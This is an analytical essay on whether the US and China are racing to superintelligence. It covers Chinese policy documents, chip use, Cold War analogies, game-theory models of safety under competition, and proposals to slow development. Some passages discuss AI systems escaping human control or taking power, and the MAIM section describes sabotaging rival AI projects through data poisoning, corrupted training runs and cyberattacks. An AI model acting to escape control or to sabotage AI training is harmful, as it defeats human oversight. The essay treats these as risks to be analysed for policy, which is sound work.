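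VandeHei describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, which is more than the State Council promised. An intelligent terminal can be a phone or a laptop, and the State Council's opinions do not specify whose adoption counts. If officials count everyone who owns a phone with an AI assistant, China could meet the target with little change in its factories. The targets are therefore better evidence of Beijing's goals than of its future results.

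According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ opinions never mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the article's author that the Communist Party still views AI "in a very instrumental way", asking what it can do for the Party's goals five years from now. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ opinions are also about using AI, so they could easily leave out AGI even if another part of the government were pursuing it.

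The five-year plan of March 2026 is a better test because it covers all of Chinese policy to 2030. AI appears 52 times in it, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's forum. AGI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) appears only once, in a call to explore "pathways" toward it, according to the writer Johanna Costigan, and the premier's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention it. Costigan infers that officials regard AGI as worth researching but not urgent.

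Chorzempa also found similarities with America's AI Action Plan. The Chinese drafters repeatedly called for accelerating AI, wrote of "fierce international competition", and used military metaphors such as storming fortified positions. Officials had used such phrases about tractors in 2015, so the phrases are weak evidence about AGI. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only Americans think they are competing.

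### Money and chips

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Chan puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, promised about $52 billion over three years in early 2025, according to ChinaTalk's debate on whether China was racing to AGI. Four companies spending at that rate would invest about $70 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the American total. The Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan programme, announced in January 2025, came to about $28 billion a year and also covered robots, biomanufacturing and new materials.

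Low spending is ambiguous evidence of China's aims, since a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips has less to spend money on. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate pointed to estimates that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Companies and local governments had instead scattered them among small data centres, many underused. A government that believed AGI was close, and that the first country to build it would dominate the others, would presumably have gathered the chips in one place.

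Beijing now wants to pool computing power. The five-year plan called for a national network that, as DigiChina contributor Schaefer explains, would send work to data centres with spare capacity. That would help a hospital or a carmaker run its models, but it would do much less for training a frontier model, which needs tens of thousands of chips constantly exchanging data over very fast links. However, the technology analyst Paul Triolo notes in the same forum that the plan also proposed exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which could train such a model. The claim that China has no central pooling is therefore too simple. China has not pooled its chips for one big attempt at AGI, but it is considering facilities that would make an attempt easier.

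China's treatment of American chips is some of the best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, according to Brookings. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought as many as it could. Beijing may also have limited imports because it expects a long race and wants to compete using chips that Washington can't cut off. Either way, it did not act as if the race would be over in two or three years.

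### What Beijing means by general AI

Much of the dispute about China's official aims is over the meaning of the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* means "in general use", so the phrase can mean AI with human-like intelligence or AI that does many different jobs, as ChatGPT does.

The Politburo, the Party's top leadership, used the term in spring 2023 when it called for attention to the development of general AI and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, top leaders had not used the term before. The meeting came a few months after ChatGPT's release, when much of the talk about AI in China and elsewhere was about AGI, so the leaders may well have meant human-level AI. But a commentary in the official *People's Daily* soon explained the term by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The industry ministry later listed general AI as a field for funding,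 beside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects it described were to have data centres of only 1,024 advanced chips.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, makes the fullest case that Beijing does want AGI. Jamestown, a Washington research organisation, traces the aim from the 2017 plan through Xi Jinping's call in 2018 for scientists to enter AI's uncharted zones. In 2020 the science ministry and the Beijing government backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures for exploring "new paths toward AGI", and Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai started programmes or competitions of their own. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Jamestown argues that adoption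 and AGI research support each other, because adoption brings in money and public support while research gives China control of the technology.

The evidence about local governments is strong. The institute in Beijing plainly works on human-like AGI with public money. The evidence from the national documents is much weaker. None of the phrases Jamestown quotes from the AI+ opinions contains the Chinese term for AGI. They concern scientific models, agents and companies built around AI, which Jamestown calls "AGI-adjacent" or "applied AGI". Jamestown also says that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions, even though he did not use the term. If every ambitious statement about AI counts as a statement about AGI, no Chinese policy could be evidence that Beijing was not pursuing AGI.

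The wording of the 2026 plan is stronger evidence against the harmless interpretation. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), points out that the drafters mentioned "general-purpose large models" separately in the sentence after *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which would have been unnecessary if the term only meant such models. They also wrote of exploring pathways toward it, an odd way to describe products that millions of Chinese people already used. Qian concludes that the government is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" ("pilled" is slang for converted to a belief), which fits both the plan's wording and the funding.

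Chinese scientists have at times brought the idea of AGI to the leadership themselves. When the Politburo met to study AI in April 2025, the lecture was given by Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that perceive the physical and social world, act in it and adapt to it. Qian also found that state-backed laboratories present AGI research as a contribution to AI+, so money from that policy can end up funding AGI research even though the policy never mentions AGI.

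### The companies

By late 2026 the claim that only American companies were trying to build AGI was out of date. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "our destination is AGI", and reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting confirmed he was devoted to it. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), wanted the company to "lead the world" in AGI based on large models. Jamestown reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said AGI was the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

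All of them were raising money or selling something, which also gives American executives a motive for such talk. Others in China disagreed. Robin Li of Baidu said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, contrasted China's practical problems with an American interest in philosophical questions about superhuman existence.

In 2026 Chinese laboratories also began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies were more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people believed. He said the companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to use American work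 on alignment and security.

Laboratories can pursue self-improvement without calling it that. MiniMax, which its Chinese competitors regarded as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that recorded its own work with software tools and fed the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian, who describes both cases, notes that neither organisation used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Companies automate programming because it saves money, whatever they think about AGI. An analyst who searches Chinese documents for the terms used in San Francisco will therefore miss some of the most important work.

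Many Chinese researchers also expect AGI to come by a different route. American laboratories mostly expect self-improvement through software alone, but several prominent Chinese scientists think a system must also act in the physical world. In their version, a model takes in images, sound and text, predicts what will happen if it acts, tries the action with a robot's body, and learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. This loop is slower than a software-only one because physical actions take time. The approach suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, and Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make the theory attractive.

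If that theory is right, China has an advantage in the AGI race that comparisons of computing power do not show. If software alone is enough to reach AGI, the American lead in computing power matters more. Either way, Chinese companies have entered the race. Their government has given them encouragement and subsidies, but nothing like a Manhattan Project.

The leadership's view of AI has also changed. In April 2025 ChinaTalk described AI as one priority among many technologies. By September 2026 Sheehan told Thompson that it was "far and away the technology they care the most about". But he also said that Americans ask whether each new result means AGI is close, while Chinese leaders do not start from that conclusion.

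### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing warned, AI might develop goals humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

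The warning is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph about risks that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that choose their own targets. Qing gave more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to the failings of international institutions, and accused "individual countries" of splitting the AI supply chain with repeated export controls. Qing did not call for a slowdown. The last part of the essay asked for red lines and for AI to remain under human control, but also for room for industry to experiment.

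Readers can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this. A government that thinks AI might escape control has a strong reason to want limits on it, for its rivals and itself. But if it also comes to believe in an intelligence explosion, it has a new reason to reach one first. Aschenbrenner held both beliefs and argued that the United States should move fast.

The essay may also show less about the leadership than either reading assumes. According to jacquesthibs, some people take it as the journal's own opinion, and some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The warning also serves a diplomatic purpose, because excluding China from decisions about AI looks worse the more dangerous AI is. Still, *Qiushi*'s editors thought the passage worth repeating and reissued it separately on the journal's website eleven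 days later.

The official press had carried such a warning before. In February 2026 a commentator for the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng said it was better to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible situation. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, raised other worries, warning that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system. VandeHei took this as a sign that Beijing cared about its own survival in power and did not worry about rogue AI, a contrast that looked too sharp two months later.

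### Can talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a race dangerous partly because believing it could make it true. If American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing to superintelligence, they might speed up their own laboratories and cut off China's supply of chips. Chinese leaders, seeing a rival make great sacrifices to build superintelligence and keep it from them, might then conclude that it must be worth having and start the programme that Americans feared.

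Two episodes from the nuclear age show which steps in this chain are plausible.

The first began in 1939, when Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission the previous December, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and the physicists went on with modest work on a reactor. American investigators learned this from papers they captured in Strasbourg in late 1944. By then the Manhattan Project was close to success. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The others continued and tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

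American fear of Germany did not lead the Germans to start racing, because they knew almost nothing about the American project, but the Soviet Union did respond to it. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies were also reporting the work. Stalin approved a small programme, then made it an urgent priority after Hiroshima. The Americans' mistaken belief about Germany had helped to start a race with the Soviet Union, which reacted to what the Americans were doing without being told that it was in a race.

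The missile gap is a closer match. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within about five years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to lower its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

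The United States nevertheless went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and its mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead helped to produce a real American lead. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then built enough at home to have more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara conceded that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and said that each side's build-up had driven the other's. The Soviet leaders might have expanded their forces anyway, particularly after their retreat over Cuba.

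In both episodes the rival responded to weapons and secrecy much more than to talk. American chip controls are the nearest equivalent in AI, and China has responded to them. Triolo, in DigiChina's forum, finds the 2026 five-year plan much more concerned with security than the previous one, which officials wrote before the controls. The new plan's drafters wanted "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies. The finance ministry has proposed giving Chinese products a 20 percent advantage when the government compares bids, and some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half the usual price for power.

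These measures amount to a race for independence in chips, which is different from a race to AGI. The controls may strengthen China's wish to compete while reducing its ability to do so.

American talk of a race has had a more direct effect on people in China who want stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at one meeting told her the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes how race talk can weaken the case for safety rules while the Chinese government is still undecided.

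For a long time, belief in superintelligence was missing in China. Rendall and colleagues, following Ó hÉigeartaigh, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. A leader who dismisses it will not join a race for it, whatever Americans say. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that this disbelief is weakening. Chinese founders seem to have taken up AGI largely because OpenAI and then DeepSeek succeeded. ChinaTalk reports that the investor Allen Zhu, who had called believers in AGI delusional, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. American success in AI may do more to bring China into the race than American accusations.

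### Signs that would settle the question

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the people he criticises could agree on what evidence to look for. ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that it would be a sign that China's aims had changed if the government or major investors began to centralise resources radically while changing their tone in public. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that any American government project to build AGI should make a serious intelligence effort to find out how far China has got, because Western observers have tended to overestimate its progress. Much of the evidence, such as data centres' electricity use and the number of smuggled chips, is public or nearly so.

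| What to watch | What a state race to superintelligence would look like | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use of chips | Beijing gives most of the best ones to one or two laboratories | Many owners, with a network for sharing spare capacity |
| Imports of chips | Laboratories may buy all the American chips they can get | Beijing has limited purchases to help Chinese chipmakers |
| Official goals | A date and a budget for AGI | Dates for adoption, while AGI is something to "explore" |
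| Publication | Laboratories stop sharing their best methods and weights | Most still publish, though some keep their best models closed |
| Approval of new models | Regulators exempt the most capable models | In early 2025 some companies still waited months for a licence |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. A laboratory may stop publishing because it wants to charge for its model, as OpenAI did, and Beijing could set a date for AGI merely to encourage investors. Chip use is harder to fake, because a very large cluster needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Cottier and Bye used such images to estimate the size of Horinger. But size alone would also mislead, because export controls could keep China's largest cluster small even if its leaders badly wanted AGI. The share of China's good chips that goes into a single training effort would be a better sign.

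## The case that nobody can win safely

Some critics of racing agree with its supporters that superintelligence may come soon, that it could let one state dominate all others, and that China might want it too. They still think a race would be a mistake, because even the winner would probably lose more than it gained.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman take two premises from the people they criticise: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved too fast for rivals to keep up and could defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises: war, loss of control, and tyranny at home.

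The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack a project to build superintelligence before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons the rival might hold back. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and nobody would need to beat it. It might not know about the project, but the project would need enormous, visible data centres. Or it might expect to win, which implies a race too close for anyone to have time to slow down for safety. Better security doesn't help much, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the models has more reason to attack.

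This step is weaker than it looks, because a government can believe in superintelligence enough to fund a programme without being sure enough to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless activity. They add that Washington did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An attack would be riskier now, because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons to retaliate with and had none then.

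The argument about control is stronger. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the state that built it. To get that far ahead, it would have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to check whether the methods that controlled weaker systems still worked.

Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need frontier models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is replaced twice as soon, and researchers have half as long to learn from it. They add that much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. A failed test is useful only if someone can then hold the model back, which is hardest to do in a race. Their argument about speed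 could fail if companies used AI for far more safety work than they do now, but competition pushes them to use it to build the next model.

Fearon also raised the last danger, tyranny at home. Katzke and Futerman add that a crash programme would be quick and secret, which would give the public little chance to set limits. This is a good reason to distrust such a programme, but it does not show that losing would be better. A Chinese superintelligence would also concentrate power, and Americans would have no say in it.

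### When holding back makes sense

Whether a state should race therefore depends on what its rival would do if the state held back. People who think a race is inevitable usually picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, because racing is dangerous even for a state that races alone.

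Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same result by starting from a prisoner's dilemma and changing the payoffs. They lower the payoff when both states race because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone because it may not bring a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint because the two states could then cooperate on safety.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Hold back if the chance that the rival will is above |
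|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, at the start | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, at the end | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better once p exceeds one ninth. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

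Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond the order they give, but a government can't decide what to do from the order alone. If a government dreads Chinese domination and values holding back alone at −20 instead of 0, the threshold in Katzke and Futerman's version rises from 11 to 72 percent, and imperfect verification might not be enough. If instead a two-sided race were worse than domination by the rival, because it would probably end in human extinction, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but set it aside.

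### More ways to lose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- People use obedient AI to seize power and then abuse it.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival's AI project.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until societies collapse.
- People hand over decisions bit by bit until they no longer control their institutions.

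Making AI obedient would remove only the first risk. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and stronger institutions, which take time that a race does not allow. The risks also add up. If each had a 5 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 percent.

They also doubt that winning the race would let a state dominate its rivals. That might require a lead of many generations of AI, and AI companies protect their models too poorly to stop a determined government from stealing them and closing the gap. On the five-level security scale they cite, companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, while stopping the most capable states takes level five. An intelligence explosion could create a large lead, but it would also raise the chance that no human controlled the result.

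These doubts also weaken the rest of the case. If superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, rivals would have less reason to attack, and a race would be less dangerous as well as less rewarding. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument applies only to people who expect AI to be decisive, and much of Washington's case for winning does not depend on that expectation.

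Rendall and colleagues reduce the dangers to losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The danger of losing gives Americans, who have several times China's computing power, less reason to race than it would give the Chinese. The article also describes how a race could cause a war that nobody planned. A state that is falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated its retaliation. Or hackers might secretly disable one side's forces, so that both sides enter a crisis believing they can win.

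Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of an American lead. The plan assumes that China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe.

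*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung contributed to this paper and the other two, so the agreement among the three is not independent support.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to attack a rival's bid for superintelligence, but they hope the threat of attack will keep the peace. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, they argue, none will make one. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the stand-off in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed itself.

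The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt its training data, or quietly spoil a training run to make the model worse than expected. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply might follow, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect itself. Data centres above ground are exposed to hypersonic missiles, while underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and would still employ people whom a rival could blackmail.

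Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off already exists, but that governments need to make it safer. Governments could tell each other which acts would bring which response, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake. They could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt, and no state could be sure that its rivals had stopped.

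The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, guessing what is running inside a data centre. Companies can serve customers and do AI research in the same data centres, so a leader could begin recursive self-improvement without building anything new.

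Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise other objections. Even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have seldom caused damage that was both severe and precise. If AI companies improve their defences, missiles may be the only option left, and a state might fire them at the wrong data centre. The threat also works only on governments that already believe in it. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers train dangerous models without giant data centres, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still see some value in a delay and don't decide whether it justifies the risk. MAIM seems best suited to stopping a single huge government project. It is poorly suited to the American pursuit of superintelligence, in which several companies improve their models every few months.

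### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people who build frontier models began to make parts of this case. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown, days after an employee left Anthropic over safety concerns. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

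*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this "speed limit" to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

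Unlike the people who think nobody can win safely, Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely. He opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. His position is closer to Aschenbrenner's, since he wants to use up some of the American lead but not all of it.

He drew criticism from several sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to serve themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Karpf agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself, least of all under the head of a company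 that was winning and preparing to sell shares (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Noah criticised Trump for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026). By December the plan had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

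The race is the answer to Sacks's question. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its competitors, and competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's, but a compulsory wait after each much stronger model would mostly restrict the leading companies and give the others time to catch up.

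### If only one side holds back

People who want the United States to race reply that if one side holds back, the less careful side will win. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this argument. Suppose the American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence.

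Small changes to the example reverse the government's decision. It would hold back if rushing raised the chance of losing control to 25 percent, or if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent. The two choices would be equal if it thought Chinese domination was half as bad as human extinction and expected China to keep control of its system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. China's government does not fit that description. It has neither set a date for AGI nor gathered its best chips for one attempt to build it, and US actions could influence whether it races. Chinese companies are more committed, but they need the government's permission and chips that are scarce.

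To win, the less careful side also has to keep control of its AI. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will improve, but disagree about whether the builder can keep control. If control is likely to fail, a second project does not protect anyone from the first. If two projects each had a 10 percent chance of disaster and the risks were independent, going ahead with both would bring the chance to 19 percent.

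Holding back can also mean slowing down without stopping. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so a single 90-day wait could use up nearly all of the visible American lead. But Chinese companies would have less to copy during the wait, and the Americans would still have more chips and probably better unreleased models. Helping a rival with safety can mean giving up even less. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing AI safety methods in the same way, since no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. Sharing is easiest when the methods don't also make the rival's models more capable.

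The most important number is the chance of losing control of superintelligence, and nobody can calculate it yet. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control. Taking time to study the risk would put the United States at much less of a disadvantage while it is ahead than if China drew level.

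## How competition lowers safety in formal models

The chance of losing control of an AI depends partly on how much care its builders take, and competition affects how much care they can take without falling behind. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this argument precise. The models can show which changes would make a race more or less dangerous, but they can't predict the chance of a real disaster, because nobody can measure most of the numbers that go into them.

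### The basic model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model that several later researchers have extended. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

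Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Winning this way is worth almost s − d to the laggard, because that is the chance its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard will therefore overtake if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

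The leader can thus afford safety of only d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than that. It still wins, but the threat from the laggard forces it to take less care than it would alone. With a gap of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e, at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Talk of a race can change both numbers. Politicians who say that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe raise e, if developers believe them. Those who warn that China is about to catch up shrink the lead that developers think they have. In the middle row, a leader that wrongly believed its lead was only 0.1 would halve its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 percent. An accurate warning would lower the leader's safety by the same amount.

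These percentages are not forecasts. d is measured in units of the progress a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If that saved a year, a gap of 0.2 would be about ten weeks, and the roughly three-month lead of the best American models over the best Chinese open-weight ones would be 0.25. If it saved only three months, the same lead would be 1, and the leader could take every precaution without falling behind, even against a bitter enemy. Speeding up safety work can therefore help as much as lengthening the lead.

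### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also studied races in which each team's capability is random. The figures below come from their formulas, with enmity set to 1 and capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
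| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each of five teams has a 20 percent chance of winning. A team's own lack of care will probably never matter, because it will probably lose. But cutting safety slightly still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would against a single rival.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities differ widely. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. In this case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

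Knowledge about capabilities can increase the danger because it lets teams see when cutting safety might help them win. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but it can win only if all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are very capable. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was always safest. Which of the other two conditions was safer depended on the enmity between teams and on how much capability mattered. In 2013 they thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Public tests now rank each new model, so this is much less true today.

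### When small leads decide the race

In the basic model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 2, 65 percent when it is 6, and 88 percent when it is 20.

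Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners on safety is tempting only if it is likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy. If capabilities are public, a state that learns it is far behind may compete less hard, but rivals that learn they are close may cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect was stronger only in very decisive races. In their main example, secrecy was safer than openness when decisiveness (m) was above 6 and more dangerous below that.

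They illustrate the model with cases from the nuclear age, one for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information. They suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up during the supposed missile gap. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Because they chose the cases to illustrate these combinations, the cases do not test the model.

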